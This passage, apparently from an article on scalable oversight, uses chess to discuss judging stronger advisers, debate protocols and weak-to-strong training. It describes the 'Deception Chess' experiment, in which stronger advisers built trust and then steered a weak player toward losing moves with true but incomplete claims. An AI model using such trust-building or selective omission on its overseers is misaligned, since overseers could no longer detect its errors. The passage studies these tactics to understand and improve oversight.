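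Engines might also help by flagging their own unreliable evaluations, which would show overseers where to look. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, notes that researchers have studied such self-assessment much more in human players than in chess programs.

### Choosing between stronger advisers

People often oversee a stronger system by deciding which advice to accept. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a small test in which a weak player had three stronger advisers, two of whom were secretly trying to make the player lose. They all discussed each move in a text chat. The opponent was a chess program that the player would normally struggle to beat.

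In the first game the player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers 1500 to 1600. Alex won without working out whom to trust, and afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that one of the deceivers was honest. That adviser had mostly suggested good moves to build trust, and once correctly talked Alex out of a poor queen move that Zane, the honest adviser, had recommended. Later Zane suggested a pawn advance that would have led to a simple win. It looked like a sacrifice, so everyone was suspicious and Alex played something else.

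The second player, who was new to chess and had advisers rated about 1900, lost after capturing a rook. The honest adviser had called the capture a horrible blunder. The deceiver who recommended it was the only adviser the player felt sure was lying, but time was running out. The advisers could rarely discuss lines longer than a move or two, so they argued about general strategy, where the honest adviser found it harder to justify his suggestions.

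Two games can't show how often deception works, particularly as the second player sometimes misread the notation. But they suggest how a wide gap in skill undermines oversight through partial judgments. When the player can't follow variations, the advisers can only offer claims like "your king will be exposed", which both sides can make truthfully. Using hundreds of single positions instead of whole games would give better data and prevent the player from judging advisers by how their earlier advice turned out.

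When advisers are honest, the risk is instead that players ignore good advice. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice Evidence from Chess Players* reports an experiment at tournaments in Lebanon in 2023, in which players chose one of four evaluations for each of 20 positions, saw an adviser's evaluation and then chose again. One adviser was an International Master who outranked every participant and was right on 75% of the positions. The weakest players lost the most by ignoring good advice. To score higher than they would have by always following this adviser, players had to identify some of the five positions where the adviser was wrong.

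An engine's reasons might help a player judge its evaluations, if the player can check them. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) gave people solving chess puzzles one of two kinds of explanation. One kind added no new information, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The other made a claim they could verify on the board, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

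Outside chess, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested both splitting an AI's advice into its components and adding explanations. Explanations raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations made people more willing to follow the AI, but there was no sign that they made people better at catching its errors, which an overseer needs to do.

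The usual remedy, known as debate, is to add a second adviser who argues the opposite case. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that judges in several experiments were less accurate with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with two debating advisers. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the single adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A comment whose true claims leave out the deciding capture fails in the same way, except that here the omission served the adviser's purpose.

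More recent work suggests that the best arrangement depends on how weak the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers settled their differences step by step instead of debating. This improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but reduced those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison covers only one pair of advisers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four games, including the social deduction game Mafia. In that study, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger with every method tested, though debate did best for a given gap in strength.

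### Training a strong model on weak labels

Weak judgments could also be useful as training data, if a strong model can learn from them without copying their mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues tested this on chess puzzles. A small language model chose a first move for each puzzle, and a larger one trained on those choices, right or wrong. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

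(student trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor).

Suppose a supervisor solves 40% of puzzles, and a student trained on its labels solves 50% but would have solved 65% with correct labels. The student has recovered 10 points of the 25-point gap, or 40%.

Students recovered almost none of the performance gap with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% of it when the two models were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share, the opposite of the pattern on language tasks. Burns and colleagues got better results in chess by having the small model train a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest.

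Recent results are much better, though uneven. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from the weak model's activations whether that model's move was right. They then trained the student only on the labels that the network rated most likely to be correct, and about 95% of these were.

| Puzzles solved | Qwen3-14B as student | OLMo2-13B as student |
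|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 6.9% | 28.5% |
| Student, random weak labels | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Student, most trusted weak labels | 44.1% | 41.5% |
| Student, correct labels | 39.9% | 54.5% |
| Gap recovered with trusted labels | 113% | 50% |

The last row uses Burns and colleagues' formula. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery from the untrained student's score, which was zero for every model, so they report 76% for OLMo2-13B. Qwen3-14B reached 48.2% with a chain of students, each labelling puzzles for the next.

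The row for random labels helps explain the Qwen3 result. A supervisor that solved only 7% of puzzles can't have taught much chess to a student that then solved 38%. The labels probably taught the student how to answer and elicited chess knowledge it already had.

The "correct" labels were also imperfect. In some puzzles, the database marked the supervisor's trusted move as wrong, but Stockfish rated it above the official solution. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues restored the official solutions, Qwen3-14B's score fell from 44.1% to 43.6%. Most of the gain came from the filter's selection of puzzles, which favoured easy ones.

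A similar filter could estimate which expert comments to trust, but it would need a set of comments already known to be right or wrong. It would also favor easy cases, which is a drawback because the positions where an engine needs oversight are unlikely to be easy. These experiments also used complete answers as labels. The label "play the rook to e8" gives a student more information than "White's king is unsafe", so the results don't show that partial judgments would work as well.

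A supervisor's accuracy isn't the best guide to its usefulness. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes weak-to-strong gains on language tasks to differences in what the supervisor and student know. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for students that learn by linear methods. A student doesn't absorb errors it can't represent, so the supervisor's usefulness depends on the part of its error that the student does absorb. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

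Li and Cai also show that comparing supervisors can't reveal an error they share. Suppose one annotator overrates attacks by 0.5 pawns and another by 0.7. Their evaluations differ by 0.2, just as they would if the first were right and the second overrated attacks by 0.2. More unlabelled positions wouldn't help, but a few correct labels would. The number needed depends on how much the supervisors leave undetermined. In chess, tablebases can supply some of those labels.

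### Where games differ

Some of these researchers argue that their methods apply beyond games. Kim and colleagues suggest science and medical imaging, where others have already found human concepts in neural networks. Hebbar and colleagues are more cautious, saying that a field needs an exact way to check part of the truth and expert annotation for the rest. They tested ACT-Eval only on chess and leave open how often other fields meet both requirements.

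Fluri and colleagues also applied their checks to forecasts and bail decisions. They asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of future events, and in 10.9% of cases its estimates for an event and its opposite added up to a total more than 0.2 away from 1. Telling the model to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%. But strong disagreements between its answers to rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, so an overseer who fixed one kind of inconsistency could not assume that the others had improved. When asked for bail decisions, GPT-3.5 refused bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but granted it when their criminal record was made worse.

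The main difference is that games have results. Researchers can often settle doubts about an engine's evaluation by playing the position out or consulting a tablebase. Such results showed that KataGo was wrong about loops and that a student trained on weak labels had really improved. A forecast for 2035 can't be checked until then. A bail decision may never be checked, because, as Fluri and colleagues point out, nobody can verify a prediction of reoffending if the suspect is in jail. An overseer can check every claim in the file without being able to learn how often true claims led to the wrong decision.
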